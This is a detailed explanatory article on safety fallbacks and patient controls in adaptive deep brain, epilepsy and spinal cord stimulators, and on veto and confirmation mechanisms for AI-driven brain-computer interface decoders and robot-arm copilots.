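Neither document settles how to design an implant that uses AI. FDA's recommendations are not binding, and the agency notes that implants raise further questions, such as those about long-term use. The guidance gives no specific advice on machine learning, and FDA asks developers to discuss their plans with the agency. ANSI, the American standards body, says the standard covers neural networks. But according to the standard's introduction, classical ways of validating software may not be enough to keep risks acceptable in all clinical conditions.

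### What the fallback should deliver

Marks and colleagues describe the typical fallback as a fixed setting within the safe, therapeutic range, though it can also mean turning stimulation off or returning to manual control. Suppose the invented patient's implant detects a fault. Her limits are 1.8 and 3.2 mA, and her paused level is 2.6 mA. The implant could do any of the following:

| Fallback | Advantage | Risk |
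|---|---|---|
| Turn stimulation off | Cannot overstimulate | Her symptoms return |
| Go to the lower limit, 1.8 mA | Suits the hours when her medication works | Too weak when it wears off |
| Hold the last value | No sudden change | Keeps a wrong value if the fault had already changed the amplitude |
| Go to a fixed 2.6 mA | Her clinician can test it in advance | Too strong or too weak for part of the day |

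The fixed level is the best of these for her because only it gives a known, moderate dose at any hour. It can still cause harm, because if the fault occurs just after a pill has taken effect, while she is at 1.8 mA, moving to 2.6 mA roughly doubles the energy she receives. The implant should therefore ramp to the fallback level slowly, and her clinician should test that level both before and after a dose of medication.

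Her clinician should also repeat the test from time to time. Parkinson's disease progresses, so a continuous stimulation level from the first month may no longer suit her after three years on the algorithm. One of the Berlin recordings includes a two-day pause in adaptive stimulation, and a planned pause of that length would be enough to show whether the level still works.

The implant also needs a rule for when its algorithm can resume. Marks and colleagues discuss this for spinal cord stimulators that treat pain. The stimulators' sensors can pick up noise from theft detectors and induction cooktops. The devices can run what the paper calls trust checks, which test whether the signal and the device are still behaving as expected. If the algorithm resumed as soon as one check passed, intermittent noise could keep switching the device between modes. Requiring the checks to pass for a set period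 prevents this.

### How four implants handle it

The RNS System for epilepsy delivers no stimulation at rest. Marks and colleagues describe how it responds to a possible seizure:

1. The implant compares features of the brain signal with thresholds for that patient. A crossing sets a detection flag.
2. It delivers a "therapy" of one or two short bursts.
3. If the flag is still set, it delivers another, up to five in a row.
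4. After the fifth, it stops until the flag clears and a new detection occurs.
5. A separate limit, which the clinician can adjust, caps the number of stimulation episodes per day.

A battery voltage below the safe level, an unrecoverable internal error, or electrical interference from surgical instruments puts the implant into a reset state in which it delivers no therapy. Therapy doesn't resume until a clinician reprograms the implant or, for some faults, a surgeon replaces it.

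The cap of five therapies protects the patient even when the implant has detected no fault. If noise held the signal above the threshold all day, the patient would receive five therapies and then none, because the flag would never clear. Noise that came and went could trigger new episodes, but only up to the daily limit. However, a real seizure that outlasts five therapies gets no further stimulation.

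In *Responsive deep brain stimulation for the treatment of Tourette syndrome*, Okun, Cagle and colleagues (2024) implanted stimulators in ten people with Tourette syndrome, a disorder that causes involuntary movements and sounds called tics. Four of them received Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research implant. When no tic was present, the team kept stimulation at a low level, never 0 mA, in every participant. Starting from a low level shortened the ramp-up and made the stimulation easier to tolerate. If the detector misses a tic, the person also still receives some stimulation.

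The team moved people to responsive stimulation only after optimizing their continuous settings, so every participant had a tested setting to return to. One person with the RC+S needed an arrangement of electrode contacts that worked only with continuous stimulation.

The Picostim-DyNeuMo research implants give the clinician more control over the fallback. *DyNeuMo Mk-2* (Toth, Zamora and colleagues, 2020) describes an implant that can switch between preset programs according to the time of day, movement or brain signals. The clinician writes every program, including a continuous fallback, so a mistaken detection can only select settings that a clinician has already approved. The implant ramps stimulation whenever it switches programs. The patient's manual command overrides every algorithm, and sensor triggers override the clock. The clinician must choose either movement or brain signals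 as the sensor trigger.

The newer Dy2c, which runs on the same Picostim hardware, can use a different algorithm by day and by night. *A clinical grade neurostimulation implant for hierarchical control of physiological activity* (Benjaber, Zamora and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a tank of salt water with simulated brain signals modeled on one Parkinson's patient's daily rhythm. The first test used a single threshold based on daytime beta power. Beta power drops during sleep, so the signal never crossed the threshold at night, and stimulation stayed at its 0.5 mA baseline until morning.

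They then added a night profile with a fixed 1 mA baseline and a motion sensor that raised stimulation to 3 mA when the simulated patient got up. The motion trigger worked when a researcher moved the implant by hand. That 1 mA protects sleep better than 0.5 mA is still a hypothesis, because the implant was tested in a tank and not in a sleeping patient. Still, it is sensible for the implant to stop using a control signal at times when the signal is predictably unreliable, before anything goes wrong.

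### How each fault shows

A bad signal can make a threshold rule lower or raise stimulation by mistake. If the signal disappears, the measured power is low, and the rule lowers stimulation as if the patient were doing well. Added noise increases the measured power, so the rule raises stimulation as if symptoms had returned. The table applies this to a rule like Percept's. The checks in the last column are design options, not features of the Percept.

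| Problem | Effect on the measured signal | Likely effect on stimulation | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken wire or bad contact | Little or no brain signal | Falls to the lower limit | Measure impedance; look for power below the normal noise level |
| Weak signal, as in sleep | Real but low power | Stays at the lower limit | Count hours at the limit; use a night profile |
| Movement | Extra power across many frequencies | Rises | Compare the sensing band with its neighbors |
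| Heartbeat | Regular interference that overlaps the beta band | Rises or stays too high | Look for the rhythm of the heart |
| Overloaded amplifier | Readings stuck at the maximum | Depends on how the software handles them | Detect readings at the maximum |
| Second stimulator | Pulses from the other implant | Changes with the other implant's output | Turn the other implant off briefly and compare |

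The brain signal is so small that the heart's electrical activity can obscure it. Marks and colleagues recommend placing the neurostimulator away from the heart, preferably on the right side of the body. RNS is less vulnerable because it sits in the skull. Marks and colleagues also note that stimulation can overload the sensing amplifier, after which an adaptive system may revert to continuous stimulation. This fault is easy to detect because an overloaded amplifier produces readings that no brain could.

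Electromagnetic interference from outside the body is another possible cause, because it could prevent the Percept from detecting the brain signal properly. According to FDA's summary, Medtronic's tests showed that this risk was adequately controlled.

Interference from a second stimulator is harder to recognize. Some patients have a separate neurostimulator for each side of the brain. In its summary, FDA warns that a Percept could sense the other implant's stimulation and adjust its own in response, so under the labeling, clinicians should not use adaptive mode in anyone with more than one implanted neurostimulator. ADAPT-PD excluded such patients, so the trial has no data on how often this would happen.

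The Tourette study confirms that one implant can respond to another, because Okun and colleagues used this effect deliberately. When a person's tics showed up clearly on only one side of the brain, the implant on that side detected them and changed its stimulation. The other implant, set to a different stimulation frequency, sensed that change and then stimulated its own side.

In that study, the link was one-way and deliberate. If two adaptive implants sensed each other by accident, each could register the other's output as a symptom, and both could increase their output to the upper limit. A label is a weak safeguard against this, because it works only if a clinician remembers it. The programming software could at least prompt the clinician about other implants before allowing adaptive mode.

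### Faults that trigger no fallback

A fallback mode depends on fault detection, but in the Berlin series, most of the problems arose while the implant was working as designed. The algorithm followed its rule and kept stimulation within the limits, but the signal or the thresholds misrepresented the patient's state.

One of these problems was the walking artifact that increased one patient's stimulation. Busch and colleagues recorded 15 minutes of walking and found extra power across a wide range of frequencies, not only in the band the algorithm used. They switched to sensing only on the side with fewer artifacts, lowered the upper stimulation limit, and lengthened the onset duration to 3.6 seconds. The longer wait filters out brief spikes but cannot reliably filter out an artifact that lasts for a whole walk, so the other two changes probably matter more.

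Dyskinesia can be worse because it can create a loop in which involuntary movements add artifacts to the signal, the algorithm raises stimulation, and the extra stimulation intensifies the movements. Four of the eight patients had periods of dyskinesia during the adjustment phase even though stimulation seemed to be adapting properly. Busch and colleagues treat artifacts as a possible cause in such cases, so the loop may not explain all four.

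Suppose movement artifacts push the invented patient's measured beta power above the upper threshold an hour after a pill. Her true beta power is low, and she should be at 1.8 mA, but her stimulation climbs and stops only at its upper limit of 3.2 mA. Her fallback of 2.6 mA never starts because the implant has detected no fault.

The limits should therefore be tolerable even when the algorithm picks the wrong one. Busch and colleagues normally set the upper limit when medication has worn off, since that is when the patient needs it. But they recommend also testing it while medication is working, in case an artifact drives stimulation up then. The lower limit needs testing when medication has worn off, because in four of the eight patients the team had set it while medication was working, and it proved too low at other times.

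Thresholds can also be wrong even when the signal has no artifacts. One patient's stimulation adapted well on the left side of the brain but stayed at the upper limit for most of the day on the right. The team raised the right side's thresholds from 110 and 270 to 250 and 500, in the device's units. In 3 of 16 hemispheres, beta power drifted over several days, so thresholds that worked one week could be wrong the next. During the adjustment phase, patients complained of long "off" periods in the morning and painful muscle contractions at night, which suggest too little stimulation during or after sleep.

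Designers can make some of these faults detectable. Busch and colleagues suggest software that rejects outliers in the signal. Comparing beta power with power at neighboring frequencies could also help, because a true beta peak is narrow and the walking artifact was broad. The Percept's algorithm receives only one narrow band per sensing side, so it would need more of the recording to make this comparison.

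Other faults will get through, so it helps to limit how long they last, even when their cause is unknown. The RNS does this with its cap of five therapies. A DBS implant could count the hours it spends at either stimulation limit and alert the patient and the clinic when the count is unusually high. This would probably have caught the 6 of 16 Berlin hemispheres where stimulation was stuck at a limit and, on some follow-up schedules, caught them weeks before the next visit. The implant shouldn't switch to continuous stimulation because of a high count alone, since a patient having a bad day may need the upper limit.

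### When continuous stimulation is not an effective therapy

For Parkinson's disease, the fallback is itself a proven treatment. This isn't true of every condition for which researchers are developing adaptive stimulation.

In the Tourette study, the four people whom Okun and colleagues counted as responders to responsive stimulation improved by an average of 44% on a movement tic score after six months. The six people listed under continuous stimulation improved by an average of 7%. This comparison can't show which mode is better, because the groups were small, people weren't randomly assigned to them, and Okun and colleagues formed them partly according to who had responded.

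A blinded comparison in the same study is more favorable to continuous stimulation. At the six-month visit, a psychiatrist scored videos of the participants without knowing the stimulation mode. For the four people scored in both modes, the average tic score was 12.5 before surgery, 7 on continuous stimulation and 5.3 on responsive stimulation. Some of the benefit on continuous stimulation could have carried over from earlier treatment, so the videos are weak evidence of how someone would do after a month on the fallback.

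In other conditions, constant stimulation could do harm. Benjaber and colleagues cite a study of people with lasting cognitive problems after brain injury, in which one patient's daytime stimulation ran through the night by mistake, disturbing the patient's sleep and making daytime symptoms worse. They also found that in a healthy monkey, stimulation triggered by a brain rhythm during sleep was followed by drowsiness and worse performance on an attention task the next day. If the device fell back to continuous stimulation when its algorithm failed, it would stimulate such a patient through every night until someone repaired the algorithm.

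For such a patient, the implant could fall back to a clock that turns stimulation on in the morning and off at night. A clock needs no brain signal, but it can't account for a night shift or a flight across time zones, so the patient would need an easy way to correct it.

For epilepsy, an implant could instead give a low baseline dose of stimulation and add more when it detects a seizure, since continuous or regularly cycled stimulation of the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, helps some patients. Benjaber and colleagues tested this on the bench with recordings from one patient. The baseline was 1 mA at 6 pulses a second, rising to 4 mA at 126 pulses a second when the device detected a seizure. The baseline pulses made detection slightly less accurate, lowering its score from 0.995 to 0.922 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the detector failed, the patient would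 still receive the baseline stimulation, but a bench test can't show how many seizures that would prevent.

If neither continuous nor scheduled stimulation helps, turning stimulation off may be the safest fallback, provided stopping suddenly isn't dangerous. The patient then has no treatment, so the implant needs to alert the patient and the clinic. A trial of such a device should test the fallback on its own, for at least as long as a patient would have to wait for a repair.

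## Giving the patient controls over stimulation

An automatic fallback starts only when the implant detects a fault, and the patient may notice a problem long before that. In *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) describe the safeguards in today's adaptive algorithms as basic: amplitude limits, signal smoothing, and refractory periods, during which the algorithm cannot respond again. They consider these inadequate against movement artifacts and outside interference. A patient who feels stiff or can't stop moving has information the algorithm lacks, but needs a control to act on it.

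The table lists the possible controls from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What it protects | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| View only | The settings, from accidental changes | The patient sees a problem and can't act on it |
| Switch between presets | The patient's choice, among settings a clinician has approved | The patient picks the wrong preset or forgets to switch back |
| Adjust one setting within bounds | The patient's comfort during a bad hour | The bounds are too tight to help, or wide enough to allow side effects |
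| Pause the algorithm | Treatment, from the algorithm's mistakes | The fixed level doesn't suit the hour, or the patient forgets the pause |
| Turn stimulation off | The patient, from harmful stimulation of any origin | Symptoms return, sometimes dangerously |

### The controls on real devices

Medtronic's *DBS therapy patient programmer Model TH91 for Percept™ neurostimulators* (2023), a quick guide for patients, describes a handset with an app and a separate communicator, which must be within a meter of the implant. The button that opens the therapy screen appears only if the clinician has configured it. On an earlier Medtronic programmer, clinicians could make individual presets view-only, according to a manual on ManualsLib (2015). This setting suits a patient who often presses buttons by accident, but that patient has to call the clinic when something is wrong.

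Patients with a Percept stimulator can mark events, such as taking medication, for their clinician to review. The clinician can also program event recording to adjust the stimulation cycle, so marking an event may change the treatment even though it looks like only making a record. The screen should make this clear.

Presets, which Medtronic calls groups, work well when the patient's needs fall into a few known situations. *Prospective evaluation of spinal cord stimulation in refractory angina* describes two presets for people with chest pain from heart disease. One ran around the clock. During an attack, the patient switched to the other, an "angina relief" mode that produced tingling in the painful area. Clinicians set the intensity of both modes in advance and trained every patient to switch between them. With DBS, the main danger is probably that the patient forgets to switch back, for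 example leaving a weak nighttime preset on all morning.

If the clinician allows it, Percept patients can also raise or lower stimulation with arrow buttons. An arrow turns gray at the end of the permitted range, and a revert button restores the clinician's settings. According to the older manual on ManualsLib, patients could adjust only one setting per preset, such as amplitude in one and rate in another. This restriction is sensible because if patients could raise both amplitude and pulse width, the limits would have to be safe in combination. Spinal cord stimulators have given patients more freedom. For example, a Medtronic (2013) controller let them adjust intensity, pulse width and rate.

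Patients' adjustments can also interfere with setting up an algorithm. Clinicians choose thresholds using days of recordings made at home. Busch and colleagues advise patients not to change the amplitude or switch programs during those days, because such changes make the recordings harder to interpret.

Turning a Percept off takes a tap and a confirmation, while turning it back on takes one tap. The extra step makes sense, because symptoms might return when stimulation stops and, for some people, cause a medical emergency. Medtronic warns patients not to turn it off without talking to their clinician for this reason. But the patient may also have to hold the communicator over the implant to turn it off, so stopping harmful stimulation can require two charged devices and reasonably steady hands. Once stimulation is off, returning tremor or stiffness could make the handset hard to use. A timed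 off setting that restarts stimulation after ten minutes unless the patient cancels would help. The patient would still need a setting that keeps stimulation off until they turn it back on, in case stimulation was the problem.

### Why most magnets disappeared

*History of SCS and patient-focused innovations* (Fishman, Hatheway and colleagues, 2026) describes the earliest spinal cord stimulators, from the late 1960s, which drew their power by radio from a transmitter the patient wore. Patients could adjust stimulation within a range the physician prescribed, and they could always end it by taking off the transmitter.

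In the 1980s, manufacturers moved the battery into the body. Patients no longer had to wear a power source, but they needed a way to signal the implant to stop. Physicians also gained more control over which settings patients could use. Fishman and colleagues, two of whom work for Medtronic, list this as an advantage because it kept patients from changing their therapy arbitrarily.

Medtronic's first battery-powered neurostimulator, the Itrel, came with a small patient programmer and had a reed switch, which turns a device on or off when a magnet comes near. Reed switches were already used in heart pacemakers, where they let emergency staff quickly stop a device that was pacing out of control. Manufacturers eventually dropped them from neurostimulators, partly because magnets in the environment could turn off a patient's treatment by accident. After that, only a patient or clinician programmer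 could turn the device on or off. This made accidental shutdowns less likely, but it also meant that patients and emergency staff could no longer stop stimulation without a charged programmer.

Patients could control the Itrel 3, a later spinal stimulator, with either a magnet or a handheld programmer. Fishman and colleagues summarize a five-year study of it, published in 2003. Clinicians let 95% of patients adjust the amplitude. One month after implantation, 55% of patients said they changed it daily and 17% said they never changed it. At five years, 29% changed it daily, and half had not changed it since their last visit.

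Many patients had presumably found settings that suited them, although people leaving the study could also have shifted the percentages. More than a quarter still made changes every day after five years, partly because patients typically need a higher amplitude sitting up than lying down. Posture doesn't change the amplitude needed for DBS, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people with Parkinson's would adjust their stimulation. People with spinal stimulators can also often feel a change at once as tingling, whereas people with DBS may have to wait for tremor or stiffness to respond.

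The RNS System for epilepsy still uses a magnet. Marks and colleagues explain that holding it within an inch of the implant suspends therapy until the patient takes it away. The patient can also use the magnet to store a recording of brain activity. A stray magnet is less of a problem here than with DBS for Parkinson's disease, because the RNS delivers no stimulation at rest and therapy resumes once the magnet is gone. A seizure during the interruption would still go untreated.

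Clinicians can disable the magnet's stop function when they program the implant. The magnet is the only stop control that Marks and colleagues list for the patient, so disabling it would leave the patient with no direct way to stop stimulation. There may be good reasons to disable it, such as repeated accidental use, but the patient should know and agree.

### Choosing the patient's bounds

Marks and colleagues recommend that clinicians test each patient after implantation to find the dose above which symptoms improve and the dose above which side effects appear. The usable range lies between them. The clinician then has to decide how much of that range the patient may use without supervision. If the invented patient were on continuous stimulation at 2.6 mA, her clinician might let her adjust it between 2.3 and 2.9 mA.

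Such bounds can easily be too tight. *Remote Programming in Patients With Parkinson's Disease After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes 27 people treated at a hospital in Wuhan, China, who had at least one session in which a doctor adjusted their implant over the internet during a video call. Five of them had poor symptom control because their limits stopped them from raising the voltage themselves. Fixing this took only 15 minutes. Doctors widened the range of adjustments available to 15 of the 27 patients.

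Among patients in general, the share with overly tight bounds is probably lower, because people with a problem are more likely to ask for a session. The study also can't show how wide the bounds should be. Four patients developed mild dyskinesia after remote programming, and it disappeared within a week without a reduction in voltage. But the results don't show whether patients with wider ranges later gave themselves too much stimulation.

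A stimulation range that was right at first can become too narrow as Parkinson's disease progresses. If the clinician sets the range in volts, as the Wuhan doctors did, a rise in impedance can also narrow it by reducing the current the patient can reach. With a maximum of 3 volts, a patient can reach 3 mA at an impedance of 1,000 ohms but only 2.3 mA at 1,300 ohms. Setting the limits in milliamperes avoids this as long as the implant has enough voltage to deliver the current.

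The gray arrow on a Percept shows the patient that they have reached the limit of their range, but the clinic may not find out until the next visit. The app could count how often a patient tries to go past a limit and alert the clinic when it keeps happening. The clinician could then decide whether the patient needs a wider range, different medication or an examination.

### Pausing the algorithm

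When a patient pauses Percept's adaptive algorithm, stimulation goes to a fixed level that the clinician programmed in advance, according to FDA's summary.

For the invented patient, that level is 2.6 mA. Suppose a movement artifact has driven her stimulation up to 3.2 mA while her medication is working, and she has dyskinesia. Pausing cuts the energy she receives by about a third, but 2.6 mA is still well above the 1.8 mA she should be getting. If the algorithm is stuck at 1.8 mA after her medication has worn off, pausing helps by raising the current to 2.6 mA, but she may need 3.2 mA. Since the paused level may not match her needs in either case, she should be able to fine-tune it within bounds, as she could with ordinary continuous stimulation.

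Designers also have to decide how a pause ends. The RNS magnet suspends therapy only while the patient holds it in place, so nobody can forget to restart it. Holding a magnet would be impractical for a Parkinson's patient who wants to stay off the algorithm for a weekend. A pause that lasts until the patient ends it would be more useful, but the patient could forget about it and lose the benefits of adaptive stimulation for weeks. Restarting the algorithm automatically could bring back the problem that led to the pause. A daily reminder with a resume button seems the better choice.

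### Benjamin Stecher's account

On September 12, 2026, Benjamin Stecher, who has Parkinson's disease, published a patient account in Tomorrow Edition of an algorithm that kept dropping stimulation. The account shows what can happen when a patient's only effective control is to pause or leave adaptive mode.

During the weeks when his stimulation kept falling to its lower limit, Stecher moved more slowly than he had in some time, his range of motion shrank, and his speech became more slurred. He shuffled more and fell a few times. He also had more episodes of freezing, in which a person suddenly can't step forward.

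Stecher writes that in adaptive mode he couldn't make the minor adjustments he could make with continuous stimulation, so even a small change required a clinic appointment. He wants patients to have some ability to adjust the range in which the algorithm works. He eventually switched back to continuous stimulation to regain control. The switch was easy, but he felt guilty about the hours his clinical team had spent tuning the algorithm.

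He also objects to relying on beta power alone, because movement and medication can obscure it and it can drop even as symptoms get worse. He would like algorithms to also use data from wearable sensors. In a note included in the post, the neurologist Alfonso Fasano responds that adaptive stimulation can do more than detect beta frequencies and that "we're learning new tricks daily" now that it is on the market.

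Both have a point about beta. The review by Koeglsperger and colleagues, which Fasano co-wrote, reports that beta activity explains only about 17% to 20% of the variation in symptom severity between patients, but cautions that this doesn't show how well beta tracks one patient's symptoms from moment to moment. It also describes a blinded trial in which an algorithm guided by faster gamma rhythms reduced the time patients spent with bothersome symptoms. The Percept's approved algorithm can't use those rhythms, because the sensing band in FDA's summary for the device stops at 30 Hz, below them. Fasano's note doesn't address the missing patient controls, though, and patients would still need them even with a better signal.

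Stecher doesn't name his device, and his post includes no recordings, so readers can't tell how much of his decline came from the algorithm. His experience also isn't typical of trial participants. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that 44 of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase of ADAPT-PD stayed on adaptive stimulation. But people who did badly earlier were less likely to reach that phase. The Berlin clinicians also saw the same kind of fault.

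Medtronic's instructions and FDA's description of the patient app don't establish whether the arrow buttons for small adjustments work while the adaptive algorithm is running. Medtronic's 2023 quick guide and its guide for the newer Percept RC both say the arrows are available only if the clinician enables them, and the quick guide doesn't mention adaptive mode when describing them. FDA's description names one control specific to adaptive mode, the pause. These documents are compatible with Stecher's account but don't confirm it, and the answer could depend on the model and software version. Trying the arrows with the algorithm on would show whether they work on a particular device.

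### What an arrow could change in adaptive mode

With continuous stimulation, an arrow can change the amplitude directly. In adaptive mode, the algorithm might undo that change within minutes, so the arrow has to change something the algorithm uses, such as the target, the stimulation limits or the ramp.

Changing the target would come closest to fixing the cause of Stecher's problem. In Percept's dual threshold mode, the target is the range between the two signal thresholds. When stimulation stays at the lower limit, Busch and colleagues recommend lowering the upper threshold so that a weaker signal raises stimulation. A patient would find this hard to do by feel. The final upper thresholds in Berlin ranged from 225 to 3,160 in the device's units, so no single step size would suit everyone. The amplitude also takes minutes to respond, so a patient who felt no improvement might keep lowering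 the thresholds until stimulation stayed at the upper limit all day.

Closed-loop spinal stimulators have a target that makes more sense to a patient. After each pulse, they measure the evoked compound action potential (ECAP), the combined electrical response of the nerve fibers the pulse activated, and adjust the next pulse to keep this response at the target size. Fishman and colleagues note that the ECAP corresponds closely to what the patient feels. A patient who raised the target would probably notice stronger stimulation right away and could turn it back down. The match isn't perfect. Marks and colleagues point out that the sensation can change even when the measured response stays constant, because movement changes the distance between the spinal cord and the recording electrode.

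Medtronic's user guide for Inceptiv, one of these stimulators, describes a programmer that patients use to view and adjust their treatment. Medtronic's patient brochure shows the closed-loop preset beside another preset in the app. One product can therefore offer both automatic control and patient adjustment, but patients who can adjust their treatment can't necessarily adjust the ECAP target. In the system Marks and colleagues describe, the clinician and patient choose the stimulation limits together, and the patient can come back if pain relief falls short.

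Patients who can choose between fixed and closed-loop stimulation may still choose closed-loop. In *Early outcomes with a flexible ECAP based closed loop*, 87% of participants used a closed-loop setting more than any other at three months. Of the seven who didn't, four lacked a consistent signal at comfortable amplitudes, one had a pacemaker that interfered, and two used a mixture of fixed and closed-loop stimulation. The study had no control group and its participants were being treated for pain, so it is only indirect evidence for DBS.

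For Parkinson's disease, the stimulation limits are better suited to patient control than the target. Raising the lower limit increases stimulation even if the control signal has vanished. The Berlin team raised it from 2.2 to 2.4 mA for a patient whose tremor kept returning at the lower limit, especially before the next dose of medication. A patient could make a change that small within bounds. Raising the upper limit is riskier because it lets a faulty algorithm deliver more current.

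A ramp control would help patients who find changes in stimulation unpleasant by letting them slow the changes down, though relief would come later. It would not have helped Stecher while his stimulation was at the lower limit.

The algorithm could also take the patient's reports as an input, which Koeglsperger and colleagues say researchers are still exploring. They warn that reports are subjective and infrequent, and depend on the patient remembering to make them. In ADAPT-PD, participants were only slightly more likely to choose an adaptive mode that gave them more good "on" time than one that gave them less. They may have valued something the diary didn't measure or found the difference hard to judge. Until researchers know which, a patient's button press should change stimulation within fixed bounds but not retrain the algorithm.

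### A control that only narrows the range

The hypothetical patient's clinician could let her narrow the range of stimulation amplitudes by raising the lower limit or reducing the upper one, but not widen it past the original limits. The algorithm could then choose only amplitudes the clinician had already allowed.

Suppose the patient may raise the lower limit from 1.8 mA to at most 2.4 mA and reduce the upper limit from 3.2 mA to no less than 2.6 mA. Before enabling this, her clinician tests 2.4 mA while her medication is working, to check for dyskinesia, and 2.6 mA after it has worn off, to check that the stimulation still controls her symptoms. Each press moves a limit by 0.2 mA, and the app waits ten minutes before accepting another press in the same direction, so that she can feel the effect first.

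One morning, her control signal is too weak, so stimulation stays at 1.8 mA even though she is stiff and shuffling. She presses the up arrow twice, ten minutes apart, which raises the lower limit to 2.2 mA and increases the energy she receives by about half. The table compares this with her other choices.

| Her response | Stimulation now | After her next pill takes effect | If beta power later rises above the threshold |
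|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for an appointment | 1.8 mA | 1.8 mA | Up to 3.2 mA |
| Pause the algorithm | 2.6 mA | 2.6 mA | 2.6 mA |
| Raise the lower limit | 2.2 mA | 2.2 mA | Up to 3.2 mA |

Pausing gives her more stimulation right away, but stimulation then stays at 2.6 mA even when her medication is working and she needs less. Raising the lower limit gives her some relief and keeps the algorithm running. If 2.2 mA causes dyskinesia after her pill, she can press the down arrow, which first undoes her earlier presses. Once both limits are back at the clinician's values, the down arrow lowers the upper limit, which she would need if a walking artifact drove stimulation too high.

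She could still mistake dyskinesia for tremor and press up when she should press down, and stimulation can itself affect how well she judges her own state. But she can raise the lower limit only to 2.4 mA, which is less than the 2.6 mA she already gets by pausing. If she moves both limits as far as they go, the algorithm can vary stimulation only between 2.4 and 2.6 mA, which is close to continuous stimulation.

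Her changes should last until she reverses them, because a change that expired overnight could leave her stiff in the morning. If she still needs a raised lower limit after three days, the app should alert the clinic, since her thresholds are probably wrong and only the clinician can reset them. A trial could test the arrows by giving each patient two weeks with them and two weeks with only the pause, in random order. It should measure falls and hours of dyskinesia as well as "on" time, because a patient who can raise stimulation may accept more dyskinesia to walk more easily.

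## Letting the user stop or confirm what an AI decoder does

A person with a stimulator can pause the algorithm when something feels wrong. With a decoder, pausing then may be too late, because the voice may already have spoken the sentence or the robot arm closed on the wrong object. The user needs a chance to step in earlier.

van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, review what control means for people who speak through a brain interface. They distinguish executory control, which determines whether anything comes out, from guidance control, which determines what comes out. An on/off command gives the user executory control, and a choice between candidate sentences gives guidance control. They found that design mechanisms for guidance control are still largely conceptual.

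### How decisions slip away from the user

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He used a speech decoder at home for more than 3,800 hours. Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder estimates which speech sound he is trying to make. Language models then turn the sounds into likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

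When the brain signal is ambiguous, the language models still produce English. The man rated one decoded sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", only "mostly correct", and a listener couldn't tell which words he had intended.

A chatbot can write more of the user's sentence. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* (2025), a volunteer with an implant from the US company Neuralink uses the chatbot Grok to suggest and draft his replies, which lets him converse at normal speed. He may accept a draft because it matches what he meant, or because writing his own would take longer.

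Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argues that software that adapts to its user can become faster and more fluent while drifting away from what the user means if it treats quick acceptance as success. This is still a hypothesis, which Nagarajan proposes testing by keeping the decoded brain signals the same, varying only the AI assistance, and asking users whether they endorse the result as their own.

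The decoder can also act before the user consciously tries to. Nancy Smith, who was paralyzed from the neck down in a car crash, had one implant in her motor cortex and another in her posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning. When she imagined playing an on-screen piano, the interface played simple tunes. Scientific American reports that she felt the keys "just automatically hit themselves", without her thinking about it. Richard Andersen, who led the trial, explains that the system had learned to detect her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to play.

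Smith doesn't seem to have complained of wrong notes, so her case shows a loss of the feeling of acting more clearly than a loss of control. But if Andersen is right, she couldn't veto a note, because it sounded before she knew she was about to play it. Researchers could measure this by asking users to change their minds at the last moment and counting how often the decoder acts anyway.

Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, and her colleagues also warn in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) that an AI agent could start a movement before the user has consciously committed to it. Delaying each action by half a second would give the user time to cancel it. The delay would spoil a piano performance but would hardly matter for a payment.

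### AI copilots for cursors and robot arms

An AI copilot infers the user's goal and helps carry out the action. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested copilots with four people, one of them paralyzed from the waist down. They wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). This signal is much noisier than one from an implant, so a copilot can help more.

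With a cursor copilot, the three participants without paralysis hit targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralyzed man 3.9 times as fast, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralyzed man also used a robot arm with a camera-based copilot to move four blocks to their marked places in about six and a half minutes, a task he couldn't complete without the copilot.

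According to the study's supplement, the arm picked up or put down a block automatically whenever it came within 2.54 cm of the center of an available goal. The user steered the arm, but the copilot controlled the gripper. Neighboring blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, which left some room to steer between them, but a user who passed over one block on the way to another would have picked up the wrong one.

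The same man's results suggest how much it helps to be able to undo a mistake. Single-block trials ended as soon as he put the block down anywhere, and he succeeded in 10 of 32 with the copilot and none of 32 without it. In the four-block task, he could pick up a misplaced block and move it, and the review gives his success rate as 93%. The tasks also had different time limits, so being able to correct errors explains only part of the gap.

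A veto would add little time here. The arm could stop above a block, highlight it on a screen and wait two seconds for a cancel signal before gripping it. Moving four blocks takes at least eight pick or place actions, so the waits would add at least 16 seconds, or about 4%, to a task of about 390 seconds.

The cancel signal should come from somewhere other than the EEG, because a man who cannot reliably place a block with his EEG probably can't reliably cancel a grasp with it either, but he can use his hands or voice. Douglas and colleagues reached a related result in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, which compared three levels of robot control in a kitchen. Full automation, in which users chose only a food or drink, was the most efficient. But the middle level, in which users picked objects and places with their eyes and used EEG to pick actions, was more reliable when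 the EEG was noisy, according to PsyPost's *Brain controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload*. All participants were healthy adults.

### The veto that Clausen and colleagues proposed

Clausen, Fetz and colleagues proposed in *Help, hope, and hype* (*Science*, 2017) that every semiautonomous system controlled by a brain interface should include a veto, such as an override through voluntary eye movements. An eye-movement veto is separate from the brain signal, but people with complete locked-in syndrome cannot use it because they cannot move their eyes.

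Clausen and colleagues write that a user who fails to use the veto could be liable for an injury, just as a driver can be for failing to brake. This is fair only if the user had time to react and a working veto signal. An arm that grasps as soon as it comes within range offers neither, and a manufacturer shouldn't be able to shift blame to the user by adding a veto that nobody could use in time. Clausen and colleagues do say that the reliability of the veto signal should determine where people may safely use such a system.

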